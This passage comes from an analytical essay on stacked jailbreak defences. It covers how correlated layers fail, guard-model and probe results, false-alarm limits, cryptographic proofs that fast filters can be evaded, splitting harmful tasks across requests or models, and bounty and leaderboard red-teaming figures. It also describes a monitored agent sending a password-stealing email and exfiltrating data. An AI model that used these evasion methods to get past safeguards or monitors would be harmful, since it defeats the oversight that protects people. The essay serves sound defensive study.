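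The layers may still not be independent, because uneven difficulty across goals is enough to make them fail together, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The attack succeeded against the middle probe 73% of the time and against the early probe 75% of the time. If those successes were independent, the attacker would beat both probes on about 55% of goals. With the measured correlation of 0.646, the two-layer formula gives 67%.

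Another reason no pair stands out is that five of the six layers other than the guard had almost no effect on the attack. Comparing two of those layers is much like comparing two attacks on an undefended model, so the result is weak evidence about whether effective layers share weaknesses.

The guard model is effective, but it let through too few attacks for a useful comparison with the other layers. Its correlations with them were between 0.014 and 0.110, and we would expect values this low from any layer that blocks nearly everything. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their method works only where safeguards fail fairly often, and they regard measuring dependence between strong safeguards as an open problem.

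### The same prompts sent to every layer

To measure failures on the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final prompts from one run of all eight searches, seven against the layers and one against undefended Vicuna. They then tested all 800 prompts on every layer and on the undefended model.

| Layer | Prompts blocked | Prompts that got the target's own answer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
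| None | 0 | 800 | 73.5% |
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 800 | 73.5% |
| Early probe | 0 | 800 | 73.5% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 7 | 793 | 72.8% |
| Middle probe | 30 | 770 | 71.1% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 0 | 3 | 71.3% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0 | 0 | 57.0% |
| Guard model | 786 | 14 | 1.4% |

The likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither did anything. Four of the seven layers returned the target's own answer to nearly every prompt. A researcher who didn't compare them with the undefended model could easily mistake inactive layers for layers with the same weaknesses.

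For most pairs, the correlation contained almost no information about the pair itself. In 18 of the 21 pairs, at most one layer changes how the target produces its answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed could predict each of these 18 correlations to within 0.040 using only how closely each layer's results matched those of the undefended model.

Prompts adapted to one layer also worked about as well against the others. Excluding the guard model, their average success rate was 71.7% against the layer they were adapted to and 69.5% against the rest. This looks like the transfer of attacks between image classifiers, but here the attacker had nothing to adapt to in most of the layers.

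A layer can also block many prompts without adding much protection. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its results barely differed from the undefended model's because most of those prompts would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295, but many of those would have succeeded.

### The guard model under a second attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the tests on Vicuna with a different attack, in which a language model reads the target's reply and rewrites the prompt. This attack tried a median of only 24 candidate prompts per goal, compared with 720 for the original search. As expected with fewer candidates, it succeeded much less often against the undefended model (22%) and against every layer except the guard.

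Rewritten requests succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the original search. Counting each run separately, the rewritten requests achieved 55 goals past the guard that the original search missed, while the original search achieved six that the rewritten requests missed. The guard flagged most of the original search's prompts as jailbreak attempts but more often classified the rewritten requests as harmless.

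Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of these attempts still failed. But 78% failed without any safeguards, so the guard may have added very little protection against this attack. The comparison isn't exact, because the attacker searched separately in each case and could have found different prompts.

The finding about pairs held up under the second attack. The three undefended runs had an average correlation of 0.296, and only one of the 15 pairs without the guard exceeded that average, by 0.030. The individual correlations in the average ranged from 0.178 to 0.402, so that excess is again well within the noise.

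### Attacking the assembled stack

A developer might try to predict how well a stack will work by testing its layers separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this by counting the goals that the attacker reached against every layer when attacking each one separately. They then ran the original search against the assembled stack. The table gives attack success rates for Vicuna.

| Stack | Predicted from separate attacks | Best single layer | Measured |
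|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Six layers, without the guard | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Middle probe and refusal-priming prompt | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Token-anomaly filter and aggregator | 59% | 65% | 66% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six-layer stack did better than its best layer, but by 7 percentage points instead of the predicted 17. The measured success rate was higher than predicted for the six-layer stack and all four pairs, and the difference was statistically significant.

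Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the error to interactions between layers, which tests of single layers can't detect. But their prediction method would also produce a similar error without any interactions. A search can miss a goal by bad luck, and if we count only the goals reached in every separate attack, we treat that bad luck as protection. If two attacks on the undefended model each reach 74% of the goals, with a correlation of 0.620, about 67% of the goals are reached in both. The method would predict a success rate of 67% for two layers that do nothing, when the true rate is 74%. This is close to what happened with three of the four pairs. Interactions may still matter, but these pairs provide little evidence for them.

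With all seven layers in place, 7 of 300 attempts succeeded, compared with 9 of 300 for the guard model alone, so the other six layers made no measurable difference. But this test used the original attack, which the guard alone nearly always stopped. It didn't measure how much the other layers would add against an attack that often gets past the guard.

The August version of the study found the opposite error for the six layers without the guard. The separate attacks predicted a success rate of 19%, but the search against the assembled stack found no passing prompt for any of the 100 goals. One difference is that the August version set its thresholds on the same harmless prompts it later used to measure refusals, which made the token-anomaly filter much stricter. With thresholds set on outside data, attack success against that filter rose from 35% to 64%.

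The change in thresholds may explain part of the reversal, though other changes may also have contributed. Even in August, Alotaibi and Ahmed noted that the result did not rule out the existence of a passing prompt.

### What the stack did to harmless requests

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured refusals on 100 harmless prompts that the benchmark matches to its harmful goals, and on 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. They counted every unanswered prompt, whether a layer blocked it or the target refused. These are the results for Vicuna.

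| Safeguards | Matched prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 16% |
| Likelihood filter | 8% | 16% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 8% | 16% |
| Early probe | 15% | 17% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 20% | 31% |
| Middle probe | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 39% | 86% |
| All seven, combining their separate refusals | 60% | 90% |
| All seven, if they refused independently | 81% | 97% |
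| All seven, measured | 83% | 99.5% |

When tested separately, the layers often refused the same harmless prompts, which should have limited how many the full stack refused. At least one layer refused only 60 of the 100 matched prompts. The assembled stack refused those 60 and another 23 that no layer had refused by itself. On OR-Bench, it answered only 2 of the 400 prompts.

The assembled stack refused 83% of the matched prompts, considerably more than even independent layers would have. Independent layers would refuse about 68% if each layer's refusals include the 8% that the target refuses anyway and we count those only once. Counting them in every layer's rate raises the expected figure to 81%.

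The extra refusals are better evidence of interactions than the attack results are, because the harmless prompts did not depend on a search. The refusal-priming prompt changes the target's instructions, and the aggregator changes the text that the target reads. Together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. All three runs had the same number of extra refusals.

The stack blocked some harmless prompts because its thresholds did not carry over to other text. The middle probe blocked about 2% of the ordinary instructions used to set its threshold, but 26% of the matched harmless prompts.

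Against the original attack, the guard model alone let through 3% of attempts and refused 26% of the matched harmless prompts. Adding the other six layers lowered attack success only slightly, to about 2%, but raised refusals of the harmless prompts to 83%.

### The second target and the limits of the study

Llama-2 was harder to attack. Without safeguards, the search reached only about 15% of the goals, which left fewer successes to compare. The correlations between its three undefended runs were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, a range so wide that no pair of safeguards could be distinguished from the average. Adjusting for goal difficulty removed 34% of the correlation between layers, compared with 71% on Vicuna.

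After two runs on Llama-2, no pair exceeded the baseline, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result. The third run lowered the average baseline from 0.504 to 0.304, and eight pairs were then above it. A baseline from only two runs is therefore unreliable.

The full stack on Llama-2 let through none of 300 attempts. The six layers without the guard let through 6.3%, compared with a predicted 1.3%, and did no better than the refusal-priming prompt alone, which let through 5.3%. The refusal results were uninformative because Llama-2 without safeguards already refused half of the matched harmless prompts and 88% of the OR-Bench prompts. With all seven layers, it refused every prompt in both sets.

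Even the undefended success rate of 15% understates the risk to Llama-2. When the search targeted the perturbation aggregator, it found prompts that succeeded 42% of the time against the undefended model. The same prompts succeeded 53% of the time against the aggregator. The difference could be due to chance, but this kind of defence could plausibly make attacks more likely to succeed. If garbling a prompt makes the model less likely to refuse, most of the garbled copies get harmful answers, and the aggregator returns one of them.

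Both targets are small models released in 2023, and the field has advanced considerably since then. The tests also covered only single prompts, one benchmark and one order of layers. Reordering the layers would create a different system, because some layers change the input to later ones. The results therefore can't give an effective number of layers for stacks around current models.

Grading was another source of error. The automated grader changed its verdict on whether an attack had succeeded 4.7% of the time when it was sent the same response twice. One researcher labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts and judged 494 of the attacks successful, compared with 402 under the automated labels. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so the automated labels were probably more accurate overall than this suggests. With the human labels, the baseline correlation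 fell slightly, to 0.594, and no pair that excluded the guard had a higher correlation.

This design also can't be used to identify why the layers fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected the cause to be the target model that all the layers surround. To test this, one would have to change the target's safety training, keep the safeguards the same, and check whether the correlations change.

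### Other measurements of dependence

Combinations of safeguards look much better when attackers do not adapt to them. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defences against five attacks chosen for their success against undefended models. The best single input guard cut attack success by an average of 79.9%. Adding a second, third and fourth guard raised the reduction to 86.7%, 94.2% and 95.4%. The four guards together left about 4.6% of the original attack success, whereas about 2.2% would remain if their separate effects multiplied. This comparison is rough because the figures are averages over several attacks.

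Luo and Han also combined six defences from different stages, including guards on the prompt and on the answer. This combination cut attack success by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and by 96.3% on Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, both newer models. It rejected about 8% of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A stack of six or seven defences can therefore avoid refusing most harmless requests, unlike the one around Vicuna, though the two studies used different prompts. The attacks weren't adaptive, so we don't know how the combination would hold up against someone who searched for a way past it.

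Layers that work from different evidence may fail together less often. On a set of test attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other. The combination of probe and classifier also had the lowest attack success rate.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found a bigger contrast among safeguards that check what AI agents propose to do, such as deleting a database. The stack had one layer of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text, and four language models acting as judges. Yang tested them on 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked.

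The rule layer missed 13.4% of the actions it should have blocked, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. 1.3% of the actions got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently. Two of the judges each missed 10.5%, and 5.2% of the actions got past both, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if they failed independently. These figures count an action as caught if a layer sent it to a person for review.

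If such referrals count as misses instead, any two judges together provided 1.2 to 1.4 effective layers, while the rule layer and one judge provided 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies made little difference. A pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek provided only about 1.3 effective layers.

Yang also measured what a new layer adds to a stack of three judges. Across the four possible sets of three judges drawn from four, adding the rule layer caught 86 actions that the judges had missed, while adding the remaining judge caught 22. A further set of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but did not improve the stack, because it caught nothing that any set of three judges had missed.

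The rule layer's advantage was less clear on other data. It missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection about cloud computing and related systems, which its rules were not written to cover. On another research team's collection, pairings of the rule layer with a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Yang did not claim to have established independence even on the main data, because a statistical test planned for that purpose failed.

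None of these tests involved an adaptive attacker, and Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write a dangerous action that matches none of them. The rule layer would then be as inactive as the likelihood filter was against fluent prompts, and the rules and the judge together would protect no better than the judge alone.

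## How false alarms and computing limits cap the number of layers

If a stack blocks a request whenever any one layer flags it, every layer's false alarms block harmless requests. A developer who keeps adding layers will eventually have a product that refuses ordinary users most of the time.

### How false alarms add up

If each layer has a false-alarm rate of f, a harmless request passes any one layer with probability 1 − f. If the layers make these mistakes independently, it passes all k layers with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The stack's total false-alarm rate is therefore

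F = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

Ten layers that each block 1% of harmless requests together block 9.6% of them, and 69 such layers block half.

The total false-alarm rate is lower if the layers tend to block the same harmless requests, and it stays at f, the rate for one layer, if they all block exactly the same ones. A developer therefore wants layers that wrongly block the same harmless requests but miss different harmful ones. However much the false alarms overlap, the total for k layers can't exceed k × f unless the layers affect each other. The layers affected each other in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, which refused 83% of matched harmless prompts when tests of single layers had predicted 60%.

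A system can have more layers if each one raises very few false alarms. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the production system that Cunningham and colleagues built flagged 0.05% of requests, some of which may have been harmful. Even if all of them were false alarms, it would take 20 independent systems with that rate to reach a total of 1%.

### What a limit on false alarms does to the layer count

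The following calculation uses an imaginary detector that gives every input a score. Scores for harmless inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for harmful inputs follow the same curve shifted up by 3. The detector blocks anything that scores above a threshold t, so

f = 1 − Φ(t) and p = Φ(t − 3),

where Φ(x) is again the share of a bell curve below x. A false-alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold of 2.326. The detector then misses Φ(−0.674), or 25%, of harmful inputs.

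Against the attacker with 20 free tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the stack then needs 20 × ln 50,000 / ln(1/0.2503) = 216.4/1.385, or about 156 layers. Together, these layers would block 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁶, or 79%, of harmless requests.

Suppose the developer will accept a total false-alarm rate of only 1%. Each of k layers can then have a false-alarm rate of 1 − 0.99^(1/k), which requires a higher threshold. A higher threshold makes each layer miss more harmful inputs, so the stack needs more layers, and the threshold has to rise again. The table shows this process repeated until the number of layers in place matches the number needed.

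| Layers in place | False-alarm rate allowed per layer | Harmful inputs each layer misses | Layers needed at that miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 0.0064% | 80% | 950 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010% | 90% | 1,990 |
| 2,000 | 0.0005% | 92% | 2,650 |
| 3,265 | 0.0003% | 93.6% | 3,265 |

At 3,265 layers, the threshold is 4.52. Each layer blocks about three harmless requests in a million and lets nearly all harmful ones through.

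With better detectors, whose two bell curves were four standard deviations apart instead of three, about 310 layers would be enough. Counting only the 10²⁶ or so readable texts would reduce the original 3,265 layers to about 370. These figures show how steeply the layer count can rise when a developer limits false alarms, but they are not estimates for a real stack because, like the earlier count of texts, they assume a separate random draw for every text.

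### Combining the scores

Much of the loss comes from turning each score into a yes or no before combining them. If ten of these detectors have a total false-alarm rate of 1%, each threshold is about 3.09, so an input that scores 2 on all ten gets through. But a harmless request's ten scores would add up to 20 or more only about once in 8 billion requests.

A theorem that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 identifies the best way to use the scores. The best test calculates how many times more probable an input's set of scores is for a harmful input than for a harmless one, and blocks the input if this ratio exceeds a threshold. No other test of the same scores with the same false-alarm rate misses fewer harmful inputs, so separate vetoes can't do better.

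In the worked example, the best test adds up the detectors' scores. With k detectors, the average total is 3k higher for harmful inputs than for harmless ones, and the standard deviation of the total is √k. The two averages are therefore 3√k standard deviations apart, and at a 1% false-alarm rate the combined test misses a fraction Φ(2.326 − 3√k) of harmful inputs.

| Detectors | Missed by vetoes, total false alarms 1% | Missed by adding the scores, false alarms 1% |
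|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 11% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 0.0006% |
| 10 | 0.19% | 4 in 10 trillion |

Against the 20-token attacker, adding the scores of 59 detectors would be as effective as 3,265 vetoes. The last figures in the table assume that the bell curves hold far beyond the range a developer could test, but adding scores already has a large advantage with two detectors.

Cunningham and colleagues tested a combination of probe and classifier that uses this approach. They averaged the two scores and set the threshold to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. Equal weights were close to the best choice. They picked the best weights using the test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it is.

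The theorem assumes that the distribution of harmful inputs is fixed, but a searching attacker can change it. With two detectors and a 1% false-alarm rate, the combined test blocks a request only if the scores sum to more than 3.29. A request that scores 4 on one detector would trigger a veto, but it passes the combined test if the attacker can push the other score below −0.71. A developer could prevent this by limiting how far one low score can offset a high one. Vetoes are one way of combining scores, so the best combined rule is still at least as good as vetoes against any attacker, but it may not be a simple sum.

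### When separate layers still make sense

Running every detector on every request can take too much computing. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of two operations per parameter for each token. At that rate, running 59 small classifiers would take almost nine times as much computing as running a 27-billion-parameter model itself. Running 3,265 linear probes would add only about 2% to the model's computing, but thousands of probes that read the same activations could hardly fail independently.

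Early exit saves much of this computing. In an earlier cascade by the same team, the first classifier used about a third as much computing per exchange as the second and sent it only about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used about 43% as much computing as running the second classifier on everything. A false alarm at the first stage wastes some computing but doesn't block anyone. In the later production system, fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that the first stage passed on ended in a refusal.

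Stages are also useful when information arrives at different times. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) studies cascades that either stop with the current classifier or collect more information and defer to a stronger one. A prompt filter has to work before the model answers, and blocking a request at that point saves the compute needed to generate the answer.

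Organisations may also be unable to pool their scores. A cloud company may filter requests to a model whose internal activations it can't read, and the developer may not be allowed to share the data behind its own filter. Separate layers let each team test and replace its own layer without retraining the others.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

Because of cost, filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that prompt filters can fail completely because of this gap, however many there are.

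The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover after a known amount of computation, but not much sooner, while its maker can create it quickly. In the standard version, solving the puzzle means squaring a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. The maker knows the two primes whose product is n, and can use them to compute the result of a billion squarings in a few thousand steps. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra processors don't help.

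Language models use random numbers to choose their words. Ball and colleagues show that replacing those numbers with a puzzle can hide a harmful request in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model they construct recovers the puzzle from the prompt, solves it and answers the hidden request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one, because doing so would mean breaking the puzzle.

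If solving the puzzle takes about t steps, the theorem rules out every filter whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The theorem applies to any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, and the constructed model answers nearly all of those prompts normally.

Adding more filters of the same strength doesn't help because a stack of fast filters is itself a fast filter. Suppose the puzzle that disguises a harmful prompt takes a billion squarings to solve, and each filter has time for a million. A hundred filters working side by side would each get a thousandth of the way. A thousand filters could solve the puzzle if each passed its result to the next, but together they would take as long as the model. If the filters don't share their work this way, a stack that blocks 1% of harmless prompts also blocks only about 1% of the disguised harmful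 ones.

Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on output filters, which read the model's answer. The limit holds even for some filters that run for longer than the model, but it concerns answers whose harm takes more computation to discover than the filter uses, such as a business plan with damaging consequences that are hard to foresee. They accept that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so one may still catch plain instructions for a weapon that the model gives in answer to a hidden request.

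### How far the theorem reaches

Nobody has proved that time-lock puzzles exist. A large quantum computer could break the version based on squaring, and some newer versions rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) discusses an algorithm from Anthropic that could in theory solve some of the problems meant to withstand quantum computers, but he sees no immediate threat. Even if every known time-lock puzzle failed, that would leave a gap in this proof but would not be evidence that fast filters work.

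A stronger objection is that the theorem shows only that some model defeats every fast filter. Ball and colleagues concede that their model, which has a special mode for solving puzzles, may seem contrived. They reply that an outside body that can't inspect a model needs a filter that works for any model. They also point out that weaknesses in cryptography have looked artificial before causing real damage. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network by exploiting a flaw that experts had considered a theoretical curiosity.

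*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, added experiments with 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard, an 8-billion-parameter filter, let through 34% of them in plain form and 66% to 88% after simple encodings. The smaller ShieldGemma let through 79% in plain form and 78% to 92% when encoded. These figures don't show how many encoded prompts would have drawn a harmful answer. Llama Guard was larger than two of the three models in the main experiment, so a lack of computing power can't fully explain its failures.

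Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that a related attack got past the filters of several public chatbots. Unlike the disguises in the theorem, this kind can be conspicuous, and a filter could block any text it can't interpret. That would also block some harmless requests, such as a programmer's question about encoded data.

Filters can also use the model's own computation, as activation probes do. If the model has decoded a hidden request, its activations should contain information about it. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out probes, but it doesn't guarantee that a simple probe could find that information. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, adapted prompts got past both probes. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar benefit from checking the model's answer. When attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through a long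 prompt, the request often became detectable once the model began putting the pieces together.

Ball and colleagues conclude in the revised paper that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. The theorem shows that external filters that use little compute can't protect every possible model, which isn't enough to establish that conclusion. It leaves open how well such filters protect a particular model, and how much compute a filter could save by reusing the model's computation.

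Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, similarly distinguish perfect filters from useful ones. They prove that if a model can produce any text, a perfect output filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide which texts break the rule. For some rules, such as a ban on every program that would ever take a certain action, no such algorithm exists. Every filter for such a rule makes infinitely many mistakes, but those mistakes could be a tiny share of what users encounter. If answers have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists in principle, because one could list every forbidden answer. Ball and colleagues' result concerns whether a filter can be fast enough to use.

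Amer and colleagues recommend that rules specify a tolerated error rate for a stated use and adversary, and that they control actions where possible. A monitor that can stop each action of a running program can perfectly enforce a ban on deleting a particular database, no matter how someone worded the request. Controlling actions doesn't help when the information itself is harmful.

### Harmful tasks made of harmless requests

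Safety layers can classify every request correctly and still fail to prevent harm. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues (2023) describe how an attacker can split a forbidden task into permitted questions and combine the answers. They conclude that better classifiers alone can't prevent this and that developers should treat it as a computer security problem.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that an attacker can also divide a task between models. The attacker gives the difficult but harmless parts to a strong, well-protected model and the easy but malicious parts to a weaker model without good safeguards. In tests on insecure code, explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets, the combinations succeeded much more often than either model alone.

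If the parts of a task look exactly like ordinary requests, a stack that judges them one at a time can block them only through false alarms. If a task has seven parts and the stack has a total false-alarm rate of 1%, all seven get through with probability 0.99⁷, or 93%, assuming independent decisions. The 156-layer stack from the worked example would let all seven through only about once in 58,000 tries, but it would let all of a student's seven harmless questions through just as rarely.

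Dividing a task doesn't always help the attacker much. The attacker has to know how to divide it and how to combine the answers. On a set of questions about cyberattacks, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found only a modest gain over asking directly. The gain was larger on questions about biology.

A monitor that reads the whole conversation is more likely to recognise the overall purpose. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In some tasks, users had split a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on these tasks. The AUC is the probability that a random harmful transcript scores higher than a random harmless one.

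An AUC of 0.95 is good but not close to perfect. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the curves would be about 2.3 standard deviations apart, and the monitor would miss half of the divided tasks at a 1% false-alarm rate. Monitoring a long conversation also creates more chances for false alarms. If each message had an independent 1% chance of triggering one, the monitor would interrupt half of all harmless 68-message conversations. Successive scores overlap in practice, so the real figure would be lower. Pramod and colleagues account for the repeated checks by counting a harmless transcript as a false alarm if the monitor flags it at any point.

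Timing was a bigger problem. At message 25 of one transcript, the agent decides to send a password-stealing email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A warning at message 71 would be too late, while one at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong. Pramod and colleagues gave a monitor credit only if its first warning came between the agent's first harmful decision and the completion of the goal. Every monitor did poorly by this measure on divided tasks. Timing may differ in real use, because another AI model wrote the agents' side of the transcripts and simulated the results of their actions.

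Showing a monitor more of the history may not be enough. Pramod and colleagues cite a study by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden task over several software changes. Monitors given only more history missed it, and only one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it. Even that kind of monitor can't recognise a task divided between two companies' models, as in Jones and colleagues' experiments, unless the companies compare records.

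## What deployed stacks have cost to break

Anthropic has paid hundreds of people to attack successive versions of its safeguards, and has published how many attempts they made, how long they took and how often they succeeded. Outside testers have since compared several companies' models.

### Two classifiers around a model

Anthropic's 2025 system had one classifier that read prompts and another that read answers as the model wrote them. Sharma and colleagues red-teamed a prototype by inviting people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

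The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. A language model graded the answers they obtained against those of a model without safeguards. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of the unsafeguarded model's answers. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, far too much for a commercial product.

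To measure what each layer contributed, the researchers replayed a 10% sample of the red-teamers' prompts against systems with fewer layers.

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without trained refusals | 16% |
| Model with trained refusals | 14% |
| The same, with an input classifier | 2% |
| The same, with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The input classifier cut the success rate to a seventh, and the output classifier cut it to a quarter of what remained. These are large gains, but the red-teamers had written the prompts to get past the full stack. Someone who faced only trained refusals could have asked more directly and would probably have succeeded more than 14% of the time. Even the model without safeguards gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer to only 16% of the prompts, probably because the red-teamers had disguised the questions so heavily.

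Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers that a company could afford to run, this time to block information about chemical weapons. These classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests with kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data, the classifiers reduced attack success from 86% to below 5%. The red-teamers never attacked this version, so the system that resisted them for thousands of hours is not the one with the low refusal rate.

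### Better layers and additional layers

In the 2026 follow-up, Cunningham and colleagues compared the two-classifier system with three later designs. The first replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together. The second was a cascade, in which an exchange classifier passes suspicious cases to a classifier that uses more compute. The third was the production system, whose first stage is an activation probe.

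The red-teamers now had eight questions. In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | High-risk jailbreaks found | Found per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
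| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier replaced two classifiers with one, and roughly halved the rate at which red-teamers found high-risk jailbreaks because it was a better layer. It used 50% more compute because a larger model now had to read the answers.

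Adding a first stage to the exchange classifier left the rate almost unchanged, but the computation required fell by a factor of 5.4. The newer second-stage classifier accounted for a factor of about three of that reduction, so the cascade and other changes contributed a factor of less than two.

The probe cut the system's compute by a further factor of eight, because it reuses the model's own activations. The production system also had the lowest rate of successful attacks, with one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, but a count that small doesn't establish an improvement. If the system were as easy to break as the original pair of classifiers, we would expect 3.7 such jailbreaks, and there would still be a 12% chance of finding one or none.

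Better evidence for the probe comes from about 7,000 recorded exchanges with red-teamers. On these, pairing the probe with a text classifier worked better than pairing two text classifiers. The gain came from adding a detector that used different evidence from the one already in place.

Between campaigns, Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the questions and gave participants sample questions with scoring guides. These changes should all have helped the later attackers. The published counts exclude universal jailbreaks that expert red-teamers found for the two-stage cascade outside the reward programme, with substantial effort and automated tools.

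The participant who found the production system's one high-risk jailbreak reported spending 30 hours on it. All the participants together spent about 1,736 hours, so a single attacker who budgeted 30 hours would probably have failed. Even the successful attack did not get the model to answer all eight questions with half the detail an unprotected model would give.

### The same attacks on four companies' models

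In July 2026, FAR.AI tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI for its *AI Security Leaderboard*. The researchers collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, which can form more than 100 million combinations. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The researchers set every attack in advance rather than adapting them to the models' answers.

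The test covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one of these five areas.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
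| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Estimated to exceed $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Estimated to exceed $14,000 |

The $58 figure is the total cost of the random search on Grok 4.5 divided by the 63 jailbreaks it produced. FAR.AI also estimated the cost of finding just one jailbreak in a chosen area and confirming that it works reliably. This was $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, except in biology, where neither model had a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says $58 is enough for an attack that works in every area tested, which doesn't match the biology result.

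Expert knowledge made a much bigger difference than the prices suggest. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. One person's experience therefore replaced a long random search against these two models, but it achieved nothing against the other two.

FAR.AI credits the stronger results to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. That is plausible, but the researchers tested each service from the outside and could not switch layers off. Better refusal training or better classifiers, rather than more layers, could explain part of the difference. The automated graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people checked, so the true counts may be higher.

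### What the $14,000 floor means

If 1,000 attacks drawn at random from a pool include no universal jailbreak, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the attacks in that pool are universal. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then need more than 330 draws on average to find one. FAR.AI turned this kind of limit into a price by including the cost of testing each attack.

The floor therefore depends on the size of the test as well as the strength of the safeguards. If FAR.AI had tried ten times as many random attacks at the same cost each and again found none that worked, the floor would have been about ten times as high for the same model. The floor is also compatible with many successful attacks, since 0.3% of a pool of 100 million is 300,000.

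More importantly, the estimate covers only people who search this pool without learning from the replies. They are much like the blind attacker, who can need millions of times as much effort as a stepwise one. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because each requires a long search against the live model, which was too expensive to repeat across the whole test. It acknowledges that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

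The two kinds of test gave very different results for GPT-5.5. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed attacks was universal against it. But earlier that year, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak for it within hours, according to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses, prompt industry response*. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards between the two tests, so the comparison isn't exact.

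### How long adaptive attackers take

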